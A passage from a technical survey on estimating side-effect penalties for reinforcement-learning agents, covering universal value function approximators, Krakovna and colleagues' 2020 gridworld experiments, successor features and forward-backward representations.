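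$$V(s,g)=\gamma^{d(s,g)},\qquad d(s,g)=\sum_i g_i+K\sum_i s_i-(K+1)\sum_i s_i g_i.$$

The exponent d counts one step for each object still to break and K steps for each object that would have to be mended. With K = 100, a single object that needs mending lowers the value to about 0.00003. The exponent is a dot product of two 12-number embeddings, with ten numbers for the objects and two for the totals. Changing the output function therefore shortens the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to 12. However, the program can no longer average the goal embeddings in advance, so it has to sample goals and compute their values one by one.

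Multiplying the values of goals for separate objects gives the right value for the combined goal only if the objects are independent. Suppose two vases are broken and there is enough glue to mend only one. Mending either takes one step, so each of those goals has a value of 0.9. A network that multiplies over objects gives "both mended" a value of 0.81, but the correct value is 0.

### Many dead ends in three numbers

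A different output function can also make an embedding look more capable than it is. Extending the earlier example from two dead ends to n, none reachable from any other, gives a table of values with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which again has full rank. But if the network passes the dot product through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), large positive numbers become values near 1 and large negative ones become values near 0. Three-dimensional embeddings can then approximate the table for any n.

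To see this, space the dead ends evenly around a circle, with number k at angle θₖ = 2πk/n, and use the embeddings

$$\phi(s_k)=(\cos\theta_k,\;\sin\theta_k,\;1),\qquad \psi(g_k)=a\,(\cos\theta_k,\;\sin\theta_k,\;-c).$$

The dot product of state j with goal k is a(cos(θⱼ − θₖ) − c). Put c halfway between 1 and cos(2π/n), and the result is positive when j = k and negative otherwise. With a = 1, the gap on either side of zero is

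$$m=\frac{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}{2}\approx\frac{\pi^2}{n^2}.$$

The scale a has to make up for this shrinking margin:

| Dead ends | Margin m | Scale a for values of at least 0.99 and at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.00099 | about 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000099 | about 470,000 |

With 1,000 dead ends, an error of about a tenth of a degree in one state's angle is enough to make a neighboring dead end look reachable. So although three numbers are enough in theory, a trained network would have to place unseen states with implausible precision. Longer embeddings leave more room between states.

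### Regularities a network has to find

A value network generalizes across goals only if it has learned something that holds for goals outside its training set. In mazes, it has to judge closeness by the number of steps between states, not by how much the states resemble each other. The button board in OGBench shows the difference. Pressing a button switches its own light and those next to it, so on a three-by-three board one press of the center button changes five lights, while changing a single corner light takes five presses. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value network with no built-in geometry for these boards instead of distances between embeddings.

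Closeness also has to depend on direction. Every flip in the bit-flipping puzzle can be undone, so a small network's success with 50 bits is weak evidence about whether it could have learned that ten broken vases can't be repaired. To learn that, it would need training data that pairs broken objects with goals that require them to be intact.

The network also has to join short routes into long ones and work out the value of a new condition from its separate parts. Random samples of goals are a weak test of this second ability, because most of them resemble something in the training set. *AnyGoal* (2026) provides a better test for world models, which are networks that predict the results of actions. Its goals combine positions and poses that are each familiar from training but rarely occur together.

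The same test would work for a value function used to compute a penalty, as long as it checked the values themselves and included parts that interact. A network that had learned about each object separately, but not about the glue they share, would predict no loss when an agent wasted the tube.

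## A universal value function tested inside a side-effect penalty

Nobody seems to have run such a test for a penalty. The closest is a 2020 experiment in which Krakovna and colleagues computed their future-task bonus, a reward for the goals an agent could still reach, once from exact values and once with a small UVFA. They checked the agents' behavior but not the accuracy of the values. The behavior is still informative because the agent with exact values shows what the bonus should produce.

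### The gridworlds

In every environment, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or collecting a coin.

*Sushi* is the earlier conveyor belt environment. The agent's fastest route to its goal leaves the dish alone, and taking the dish off the belt counts as interference. *Vase* works like the vase room, and breaking the vase is the side effect. *Box* is the earlier puzzle with a box in the agent's way, and wedging the box in the corner is the side effect.

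*Soko-coin* is a variant of the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, with either two boxes and two coins or three of each. The boxes block the way to the coins, and the quick routes leave boxes stuck against walls, which is the side effect. Collected coins disappear, so no agent can finish the task without making an irreversible change.

### The network and its training

The UVFA had two streams, each with a single hidden layer of 30 units and an output of five numbers. The value was the dot product of the two outputs, passed through a sigmoid. Krakovna and her co-authors also tried outputs of 10 and 50 numbers, more layers, and up to 200 hidden units, but their search selected the shortest output. This suggests that output length did not limit the network's performance, at least with this much training.

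After each move from state x to state y, the program drew ten goals and, for each one, shifted the network's value for x toward γ times its best value for y. The goals came from a store of 100 states the agent had already visited. Whenever the agent reached a state outside the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a random stored one. Drawing goals this way resembles the random relabelling that did worst in the hindsight experiments, but it suits a penalty better.

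The agents learned their task by Q-learning while the network learned its values. Because the agents began by moving entirely at random, they broke many vases in training, and the network learned from the results. A real robot could not break things this freely while learning.

For the baseline, the program learned the effect of doing nothing from the agent's own experience. It assumed no change in states where the agent hadn't yet tried doing nothing. An exact model of inaction gave similar results.

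### Results

The scores are the average number of interference events (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring.

| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
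| Future tasks, exact, baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, UVFA, no baseline | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |
| Future tasks, UVFA, baseline | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The agents with exact values and a baseline scored 0 wherever the computer had enough memory to run them. The UVFA agents did far less damage than agents with no bonus, but they still broke the vase 12% of the time and ruined 22% of the boxes in Box, 27% in Soko-coin-2 and 35% in Soko-coin-3, the largest puzzle. The rate of ruined boxes may grow with the size of the puzzle, though the gap between the two Soko-coin figures is small enough to be noise.

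Sushi is a poor test of the network because an agent with no bonus scores 0 there, so a network that gave every state the same value would also pass. The row without a baseline is more informative because the bonus in that version rewards taking the sushi, and the exact agent always takes it. The UVFA's score of 0.64 means that the network's values failed to produce this behavior over a third of the time.

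The 12% probably means that about six of the 50 trained agents broke the vase in nearly every episode and the others almost never did. Similarly, about 11 of the 50 probably wedged the box in nearly every episode. If the ± figures are standard errors over the 50 training runs, they are as large as they can be for those averages. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.12 varies most between runs when 12% of the runs always score 1 and the others always score 0. The standard error is then √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 0.05, which matches the table. The same calculation for Box gives 0.06, which also matches.

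### An uneven comparison

The exact and UVFA agents differed in more than where their values came from.

| | Exact values | UVFA |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weight β on the bonus | highest that kept the full task reward | highest that kept at least 90% of it |
| Training runs | 10 | 50 |
| Episodes per run, Soko-coin | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Episodes per run, elsewhere | 50,000 | 50,000 |

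At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bonus weighs losing a goal permanently 100 times as much as delaying it by one step, but at 0.95 it weighs the loss only 20 times as much. The lower discount factor therefore separates a wedged box from a moved one less sharply, even with perfect values. It also makes the values easier for the network to learn, because the value of an impossible goal falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in about 76 rounds of updates instead of 390. Krakovna et al. report no run with exact values at 0.95, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the network.

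The looser rule for β probably makes the UVFA agents look better at avoiding side effects in the table than they would under the stricter rule. A higher β penalizes side effects more heavily, and an agent that may give up a tenth of its reward can leave a coin behind when collecting it would mean losing a box.

The UVFA agent may have ruined some of the boxes because it had too little training. Each Soko-coin episode took 0.2 seconds, so 100,000 episodes took about five and a half hours, and a million would have taken more than two days.

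The number of runs matters least. Ten runs without a failure are, on their own, consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. But each exact agent also converged to the best policy for its reward, as computed by value iteration (which finds that policy from a model of the environment), so their lack of failures isn't luck.

### The goals the network learned

The future-task bonus gives every state in the environment the same probability of being the next goal, but the UVFA was trained on goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. Krakovna and colleagues told a reviewer that their experiments sampled goals from this store, so the bonus presumably used it too.

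The mismatch can be worked out roughly. Let ρ(x) be the share of its steps that the agent spends in state x. This is the *data distribution*. Let q(x) be the chance that x is in the store at a given moment, and U the share of steps that the agent spends in states outside the store. A state enters when the agent visits it and leaves when a newcomer takes its slot. If the agent's behavior is steady, these two rates balance when

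$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}\approx\frac{100\,\rho(x)}{U}.$$

The odds that a state can serve as a goal are proportional to how often the agent goes there.

Leaving out a state does no harm if neither the agent nor the reference agent could ever reach it. Both get a value of 0 for that state, so the omission only rescales the bonus, and tuning β makes up for that. Sampling from the store also makes little difference in a tiny environment. A store of 100 could hold all 17 states of the vase room, and drawing from it would be the same as drawing from the uniform distribution. On the 10 by 10 grid with two boxes, however, the store would hold only 0.02% of the states, and those would be the ones the agent visits most often.

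The goal distribution then depends on the agent's behavior. In the vase room, breaking the vase reduces value by an average of 0.82 for each goal that needs it whole and has no effect on the others. With all 17 states equally likely, the penalty is 0.38. If the agent usually breaks the vase early, most of the states it visits have a broken vase. If only a tenth of the goals then need a whole one, the penalty drops to 0.08. Careless behavior would thus lower the penalty for breaking the vase, and careful behavior would raise it. This could explain why the runs split into careful and careless agents. However, when Krakovna and her co-authors froze the bonus after an initial period of exploration, the results varied no less, which is evidence against that explanation.

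### What the reviewers objected to

In the public NeurIPS reviews of Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, one reviewer complained that the method needs an optimal policy for every possible goal, and asked why anyone who had all those policies would still worry about specifying rewards. Someone who knows how to reach every state still has to specify which states people want. But the reviewer is right that the method requires a lot of learning, since an agent that only has to cross a room must first learn how hard it would be to do everything else there. A UVFA was meant to make that learning practical, which is why its error rate matters so much.

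A second reviewer argued that a robot walking through a museum would need a future task for each statue, whereas a plain penalty on irreversible actions covers unforeseen damage automatically. Giving every state equal weight as a goal answers this objection, because the states include every combination of whole and broken statues. Ignoring distances, the first broken statue makes half of the goals impossible, the second another quarter, and the third another eighth.

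The objection is stronger against goals drawn from experience. If the robot has never broken anything, every state in its store has all the statues intact. The first breakage makes every goal unreachable, and after that the robot can smash the rest without further penalty. The simple return-to-start penalty has the same flaw, which the averaged penalty was meant to fix. The network would also have to give a value near 0 to a state with a broken statue, even though it had never seen such a state in training.

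The same reviewer thought the paper oversold the method by understating its limits. Reviewers also questioned the reliance on gridworlds, on deterministic environments and on goals that give a reward of 1 for reaching a single state. The last of these seems the least serious, because an agent that keeps every single state as close as before also keeps every set of states as close, so goals like "vase whole, robot anywhere" are safe as well. After the authors' reply, the reviewers agreed to accept the paper by Krakovna and colleagues. A third reviewer had always seen its main contribution as conceptual. That seems fair to the experiment, which shows that the bonus creates the right incentives and gives a rough first indication of how much is lost by approximating.

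### Left for later

Krakovna and her co-authors listed a better UVFA approximation first among their directions for future work, followed by more complex environments, random environments and a better goal distribution, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Random environments are a particular problem for this estimator. In a deterministic environment, the bonus with a baseline is the smaller of the agent's and the reference agent's values, and a UVFA supplies both. In a random environment, the bonus depends on how the number of steps to the goal is distributed, and a value is only an average. Suppose each agent has an even chance of reaching the goal in one step and otherwise never reaches it. With γ = 0.9, both values are 0.45, so the estimated bonus is 0.45 even if the UVFA is perfect. But if the agents' chances are independent, both arrive only a quarter of the time, and the correct bonus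 is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, half the estimate.

The theory of goal distributions did advance. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model a designer who reveals the true reward function R at some unknown time, with probability p at each step. Before that moment, they prove, the agent does best by maximising

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

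with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the averaged reward, which is right for as long as the agent doesn't know the goal, and the second is the average of the optimal values. The averages can run over any bounded distribution of reward functions, and the 2020 bonus without its baseline is roughly the case where the goals are single states with equal odds. The proof takes the optimal values as known. Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two gridworlds, so it did not settle whether a network could supply those values for a richer distribution. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a set of value functions and their probabilities.

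In her AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Krakovna said that even the basic tests had yet to be done in more realistic environments, such as a simulated room with walls, objects and a few vases to walk around. The most complex trial of any penalty in this family had been in SafeLife, a set of large puzzles, and it did not use a UVFA over many goals. Filan also pointed out that if a goal is an exact state of the world, returning to it means putting every air molecule back where it was. Every raw visited state in the store would then be an impossible goal, and the bonus would be close to 0 whatever the agent did. Krakovna suggested defining goals over the features that a trained agent has learned to recognise, as coarsely as possible while still registering differences that people care about.

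As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication or larger version of the 2020 UVFA test. Newer work cites the idea or uses a different method. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) mentions the future-task reward as earlier work and objects that the options it protects are the agent's own. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), which trains agents to change chosen variables and leave the rest alone, uses a penalty that doesn't involve goals. It measures how far the other variables have moved from their starting values and scales each change by that variable's range. This penalty needs no value estimates and works from the first step of training, but pushing a box one square gets the same penalty whether the box lands on open floor or in a corner.

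## Successor features and what a fixed set of features can express

A UVFA has to learn from examples how values change from one goal to the next, and its estimates for new goals can be badly wrong. For a fixed policy, this doesn't have to be learned, because the policy's value for any reward can be computed from its visit distribution, the discounted time it spends in each state. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, called this distribution the *successor representation* and used it to describe states, so that two states count as similar if the policy goes on to visit similar states from them.

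A state's successor representation lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state when following a given policy from that state. The list is one visit to the current state plus γ times the expected list for the next state, so a program can learn it with the same kind of one-step update that it uses for values. Successor representations are well suited to detecting irreversible damage. A room with a whole vase and the same room with a broken one may look nearly identical, but under a policy that leaves vases alone, their successor representations have no state in common.

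The drawback of the successor representation is its size. On the two-box grid, it has 235 billion entries for a single policy, as many as the table of optimal values for every goal.

### From states to features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of states with a shorter list of features. Let φ(s, a, s′) be d numbers that describe one step, such as whether the agent picked up a ball or which square it stands on. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w. The list w is the *task vector*, and it is all that changes from one goal to the next. Writing φₙ for the features n steps from now,

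$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w,$$

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_n\gamma^n\,\phi_n\cdot w\Big]=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_n\gamma^n\phi_n\Big]\cdot w=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The *successor features* ψ of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features under π. Scoring the policy on a new goal takes one dot product with ψ. If there is one feature per state, ψ is Dayan's successor representation.

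On the two-box grid, 200 features could record which square the agent is on and which squares hold a box. The table for one policy then has 97 million entries, about 1/2,400 as many as before.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crossed four rooms collecting objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also did well on eight others. The features there were the negated distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had built every test goal into the features.

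### Choosing among known policies

Successor features give the value of one policy, but a side-effect penalty needs the value of the best policy for each goal. Barreto et al. narrow the gap with *generalised policy improvement*. The agent keeps a library of policies π₁, …, πₙ, each trained on its own task vector, along with their successor features. For a new task vector w it acts by

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

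From every state, the combined policy does at least as well as each policy in the library. It can do better than all of them because it can follow one policy in one room and another in the next.

How far it can fall short of the best possible policy depends on three things:

$$Q^*_w(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_w(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big).$$

The bound on how much value the agent loses on a new task depends on three quantities. The first is the distance from the new task vector to the nearest one the agent has trained on. The second is φ_max, the length of the longest feature vector, which multiplies that distance. The third is ε, the largest error in the estimated values. The bound assumes that the environment works as it did in training.

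The bound is weak for the goals that side-effect penalties usually cover. Suppose all feature vectors and task vectors have length at most 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). For a non-negative reward, the bound is then informative only if a trained task vector lies within 0.5 of the new one. If there is one feature per state and each goal is a single state, any two goals are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the bound guarantees nothing about one goal after training on another.

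With fewer features, the agent could in principle train on enough tasks to have one near every direction. To guarantee a shortfall of at most a fifth of the largest possible value, it needs a trained task within 0.1 of each new one. With 11 features, that requires tens of billions of tasks.

The guarantee is often much too pessimistic. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, show that it is nearly the best guarantee possible from the reward functions alone, but can be much looser than one that also uses the learned values.

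A real shortfall is easy to construct, however. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveler in a new city who likes coffee and food, and who knows the best coffee shop, with features (1, 0), and the best restaurant, with features (0, 1). Five other places serve both in different proportions, but finding them takes a little effort. If the traveler wants both equally, the task vector is about (0.71, 0.71). Either known place is worth 0.71, while the best of the five is worth 1, minus a penalty for the effort of looking.

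A library of policies trained on "only coffee" and "only food" never finds that place. Both policies would end up at the coffee shop or the restaurant even after looking around, so looking around seems to have only a downside. The combined policy is suboptimal for most mixtures of the two tastes.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, address this by choosing which tasks to train on. They build a *convex coverage set*, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every reward that is linear in the features. The traveler's city would need seven policies, one for each place, provided that looking around loses little enough reward. But they define the set by the average value over the agent's starting states, and a penalty also needs correct values in states the agent reaches by accident. A policy that is optimal from the usual start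 can still be useless in a room with a broken vase, so training would have to start some episodes there too.

### One network for every policy

Borsa et al. replace the library with a single network ψ(s, a, z), called a *universal successor features approximator*, where z is the vector for the task the policy is meant to solve. The value of policy z on goal w is ψ(s, a, z) · w, so the network separates the goal being scored from the policy being followed, which a UVFA merges. Setting z = w gives a UVFA with the linear formula built in. Letting z range over the training tasks gives generalised policy improvement over a library.

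In the city example, the network trained on the same two tasks but also learned about randomly drawn policies, five at a time. It quickly became nearly optimal on about 50 mixtures of the two tastes.

A larger test used a simulated 3D room with TVs, balls, hats and balloons. The agent trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type of object, and was then tested on new combinations of rewards, some of them negative. The new networks did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. Using the four training policies worked better than setting z = w, and adding z = w to the four sometimes made results worse, especially when rewards were negative. Borsa and her co-authors think this was probably because the network's successor features were inaccurate for task vectors far from those used in training. When they drew z from a wider range during training, the z = w version did nearly as well.

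### What the penalty would compute

A penalty based on a library would draw K task vectors w₁, …, w_K from the goal distribution and compute

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\Big(\max_{i,a}\,\psi^{\pi_i}(b,a)\cdot w_k\;-\;\max_{i,a}\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_k\Big),$$

where b is the baseline state and s the actual one. The program looks up the successor features of the two states once. After that, each goal costs a few dot products and a maximum per state. With 1,000 goals, 12 policies, five actions and 11 features, this comes to 660,000 multiplications per state, which takes a modern chip a tiny fraction of a second.

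With a universal network, the program sets z = w_k and takes a maximum only over the actions. But ψ now depends on the goal, so the program must rerun at least part of the network for each of the 1,000 goals. The library takes less compute when there are many goals, but the universal network can use a different policy for each one.

Either way, f applies to each goal separately, as the penalty requires. The goal distribution is now a distribution over task vectors, which is easy to sample from.

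### Differences between lower bounds

The maximum value over a library of policies is a lower bound on V*, at least when the successor features are exact, because no policy can do better than the optimal one. A lower bound is reassuring for choosing actions, since the agent will do at least that well. But a penalty subtracts one lower bound from another, so it can be too high or too low.

In the traveler's city, the estimated penalty can be too low. Suppose an agent's work closes all five of the mixed places. The best value for someone who wants both food and coffee drops from nearly 1 to 0.71. The two-policy library gives 0.71 before and after, because neither policy ever went to those places, so the estimated penalty is zero.

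The opposite error, a penalty that is too large, can occur when an agent pushes a box one square to the side. The box can still reach its target by a new route that takes one extra step, so the optimal value falls only slightly, say from 0.81 to 0.73. But if every policy in the library pushes along the old route, and doing so from the new position gets the box stuck against a wall, the estimated value falls from 0.81 to 0. The penalty is then about ten times too large. Adding policies raises the lower bounds towards the true values, but if one bound rises more than the other, the estimated difference between them can become less accurate before it improves.

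Upper bounds on the optimal values would show how large the error might be. Nemecek and Parr prove that if a new reward is a sum of trained rewards with non-negative weights, its optimal value is at most the same weighted sum of their optimal values. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) extends this to negative weights, using a lower bound on the value of any policy. For each goal, the true loss is then at least the lower bound at b minus the upper bound at s, and at most the upper bound at b minus the lower bound at s.

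The range can be wide. In the earlier example with two dead ends, suppose a goal gives a reward of 0.5 for reaching A and 0.5 for reaching B, and the library was trained on each separately. The bounds on the value at s are 0.45 and 0.9, and both bounds at A are 0.5, so the loss from stepping to A is between −0.05 and 0.4. The true loss is −0.05, a slight gain, but the bounds alone don't rule out a serious loss.

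Both papers use their bounds for purposes other than side-effect penalties, but a penalty could use them in similar ways. Nemecek and Parr's agent trains a new policy only when the gap between the bounds is large. In their test on a gridworld with 12 basic tasks and 1,573 mixtures of them, the lower bound depended mostly on how varied the stored policies were, and the upper bound on how densely those policies' task vectors covered the space. Kim and colleagues force a universal network's estimates to stay within the bounds, which improved its results on new tasks by large margins. In a penalty, this would at least rule out some extreme estimates for unfamiliar goals.

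### A vase that eleven features cannot describe

All these methods assume that the goal's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Barreto et al. point out that this assumption is not restrictive in principle, since the reward itself could be one of the features. However, including it requires knowing the goals in advance. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this dependence on the choice of features "the curse of φ".

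Suppose a robot moves along a row of ten squares and can knock a vase off a shelf from any of them. There are 20 states, one for each combination of the robot's square and whether the vase is intact. A natural choice is 11 features, ten that record which square the robot is on and one that is 1 if the vase is intact. Together they fully describe every state.

Now take the goal "stand on square x with the vase intact", which pays 1 for each step spent in that one state. The reward depends on a combination of two features, and no weighted sum can reproduce it. The usual remedy is to take the closest weighted sum. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the standard formula, which is ordinary least squares over the states in the training data:

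$$z=\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\,\phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[r\,\phi].$$

Here ρ is the data distribution and z is the resulting task vector. If the 20 states are equally common, it gives square x a weight of 0.45, every other square −0.05, and the intact vase 0.1. The reward that the estimator uses is then:

| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| On square x | 0.55 (should be 1) | 0.45 (should be 0) |
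| On any other square | 0.05 (should be 0) | −0.05 (should be 0) |

A robot that stands on x and breaks the vase fails the goal completely, but the encoded reward drops only from 0.55 to 0.45, a tenth of the drop that a total loss should produce.

The error carries over to the values. The robot can stay on x after reaching it, so multiplying values by 1 − γ puts them on the earlier 0-to-1 scale. From n steps away, the true optimal value is γⁿ with the vase intact and 0 with it broken. The encoded values are 0.05 + 0.5γⁿ and −0.05 + 0.5γⁿ, which differ by 0.1 at any distance. For a robot at the end of the row with γ = 0.9, the true average loss over all 20 single-state goals is 0.33, but the estimate is 0.05. In a row of 100 squares, the encoded drop for each goal would be 0.01.

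A higher coefficient β doesn't fix this, because the errors are uneven. For a robot already on x, the penalty for breaking the vase should be ten times the penalty for moving one square away. With the encoded values, it is only twice as large. Multiplying β by ten would correct the vase penalty but make the penalty for each step away from x five times too large.

Careful behavior in the training data makes the comparison worse. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes that the task vector doesn't depend on the data distribution if the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features. This reward is not an exact weighted sum, so its task vector does depend on the data. If the vase is intact in 99% of the data on every square, the encoded reward on x is 0.99 with the vase intact and 0.89 with it broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is then the same as for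 moving one square away. If the data contain no broken vases at all, they don't determine the weight on the vase.

The robot would still behave well, because the best policy for the encoded reward is to go to x and leave the vase alone, which is also the best policy for the true goal. Similarly, in the experiments in *Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features* (2022), agents with hand-made linear vectors still outperformed the standard baselines on tasks that no task vector could express.

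*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) reports that successor features can also produce the wrong behavior, even when the features describe states well, as an agent's x and y coordinates do. A weighted sum of coordinates can only reward going as far as possible in some direction. If the coordinates are measured from the middle of a square room, fitting the goal "stand in the middle" by least squares gives a reward of zero everywhere.

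Learned features can also become redundant. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features to predict the next state and found that the features of different states grew more alike during training. This shrinks the set of rewards that a weighted sum of the features can express, even though the number of features stays the same. Adding a term that kept the features diverse prevented this.

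### Ways to widen the set of goals

The simplest fix is to add features for the combinations. With ten more features, one for each "on square x with the vase intact", the estimator can express every goal in the room exactly. In effect, this gives it one feature per state, and with ten breakable objects instead of one vase, the same approach needs 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 features. A designer who knew which combinations matter could include only those.

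Another option is to keep the 11 features and change the goals. The features can represent "stand on square x" and "keep the vase intact" exactly as separate goals, and breaking the vase then reduces value by the full amount on one goal in 11. But under this goal distribution, no goal combines doing something in a room with keeping the vase intact.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, remove the linear assumption. Their agent learns the discounted probability of meeting each possible combination of features, written ξ(s, a, φ), where successor features keep only the average. The value of a policy for any reward function R of the features is then

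$$Q^{\pi}_R(s,a)=\int R(\phi)\,\xi^{\pi}(s,a,\phi)\,d\phi,$$

and generalised policy improvement works as before. In one experiment, agents collected orange or blue boxes and triangles over a sequence of 300 tasks. Each combination of color and shape had its own random reward, which no weighted sum of color and shape could reproduce. The new method beat ordinary successor features there, and also on tasks whose rewards were linear.

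When the features are discrete, as with the vase, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's method is equivalent to using one indicator for each combination of feature values. For the robot's row of squares, ξ is Dayan's successor representation. The method recovers all the goals, but the number of combinations grows as fast as it did with added features, and a network has to generalise across them.

Their paper also restates an error bound with separate terms for the distance from the true reward to the closest linear one and the distance from there to the nearest trained task. The first distance is the largest error in any state. This suggests a simpler repair for the vase, which is to choose the weighted sum with the smallest worst-case error. On square x, that sum gives a reward of 0.75 with the vase intact and 0.25 with it broken. Elsewhere, the rewards are 0.25 and −0.25. Breaking the vase then lowers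 the value by 0.5 however many squares there are. For a robot on x, this is ten times the loss from moving one square away, which is the correct ratio. Least squares minimizes the total error over all 20 states, and the state that matters contributes only a small part of that total. In a large environment, though, finding the largest error requires searching every state, while the average error can be estimated from a sample.

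A third approach changes how the estimator encodes the goal. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) computes the task vector in stages. The first few numbers come from a fixed set of features, as before, and the next few come from features that depend on those numbers. In the vase room, the first stage could record which square the goal is about, and the second could use the feature "vase intact on that square". A few numbers would then be enough to encode any of the 20 single-state goals exactly.

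The goals that such an encoding represents exactly form a curved surface, whereas for ordinary successor features the surface is flat. The number of dimensions still limits which goals the encoding can represent. An encoding that handles every single-state goal in the vase room with a few numbers must misrepresent most reward functions that assign different values to all 20 states, such as the random ones that AUP used.

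## Successor measures and forward-backward representations

Successor features can score a goal only if the features describe it, and somebody has to choose those features. Dayan's original list of visits does not have this limit because it covers every state, but it is too long to store. Forward-backward representations train a network to find a short code for that list.

### Time spent at a goal and the chance of reaching it

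Dayan's list assumes that the states can be counted. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, extend it to continuous environments, such as a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. The *successor measure* of a policy π is the expected discounted time that π spends in a set of states X after starting from s:

$$M^{\pi}(s,X)=\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^n\,\Pr(s_n\in X\mid s_0=s,\pi).$$

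If X is a single state x, this is one entry of Dayan's list. As before, the policy's value is the sum over states of each state's reward times the time spent there, so M is enough to compute that value for any reward. If the states are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

The penalties use a slightly different quantity. V*_g(s) is the discounted chance of *first reaching* g, whereas M counts all the time spent there. To spend time at g, a policy first has to arrive, and from then on it is in the same position as if it had started at g. Therefore

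$$M^{\pi}(s,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\big]\;M^{\pi}(g,g).$$

The same relation holds when each goal has its own best policy. Let D_g be the maximum discounted time an agent can spend at g if it starts there. With γ = 0.9, D_g is 10 if the agent can stay at g forever, and 1 if it must leave immediately and can never return. D_g doesn't depend on where the agent actually starts, so ranking starting states by time spent at g gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of reaching g.

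They can rank states differently once a penalty averages over goals. Suppose a robot can be at L, one step from a parking spot, or at R, at the top of a slide that carries it through three squares and drops it into a pit. The four goals are the parking spot and the three slide squares. The robot can't reach the slide squares from L or the parking spot from R.

| Mean over the four goals | At L | At R |
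|---|---|---|
| Discounted chance of first reaching the goal | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Discounted time at the goal, times 1 − γ | 0.23 | 0.06 |

R is the better place to be when judged by chance of arrival, but L is better when judged by time spent. The two measures agree in the vase room because the robot can stand still in all 17 states. They can differ when things move by themselves, such as a dish halfway along a conveyor belt. If a goal is a set of states, the measures can disagree even for one goal, since the robot may enter the set at a state where it can stop or at one where it immediately slides out again.

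### Two networks and one trick

Every goal has its own best policy, and each policy has its own successor measure. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compress all of these into two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z. The backward network B takes a state that the agent might visit later. In the original version it also takes the action there, but *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* leaves the action out, and the formulas here follow that simpler version. Both output d numbers, and training makes their dot product match the successor measure of a policy π_z:

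$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,x)\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(x)\,\rho(x).$$

Here M counts time from the next state onward, after the agent takes action a in state s, and ρ is the data distribution. Summing a reward r against this measure gives the policy's value:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x)\,B(x)\big].$$

To turn a reward into a task vector, the program averages r(x)B(x) over states from the training data.

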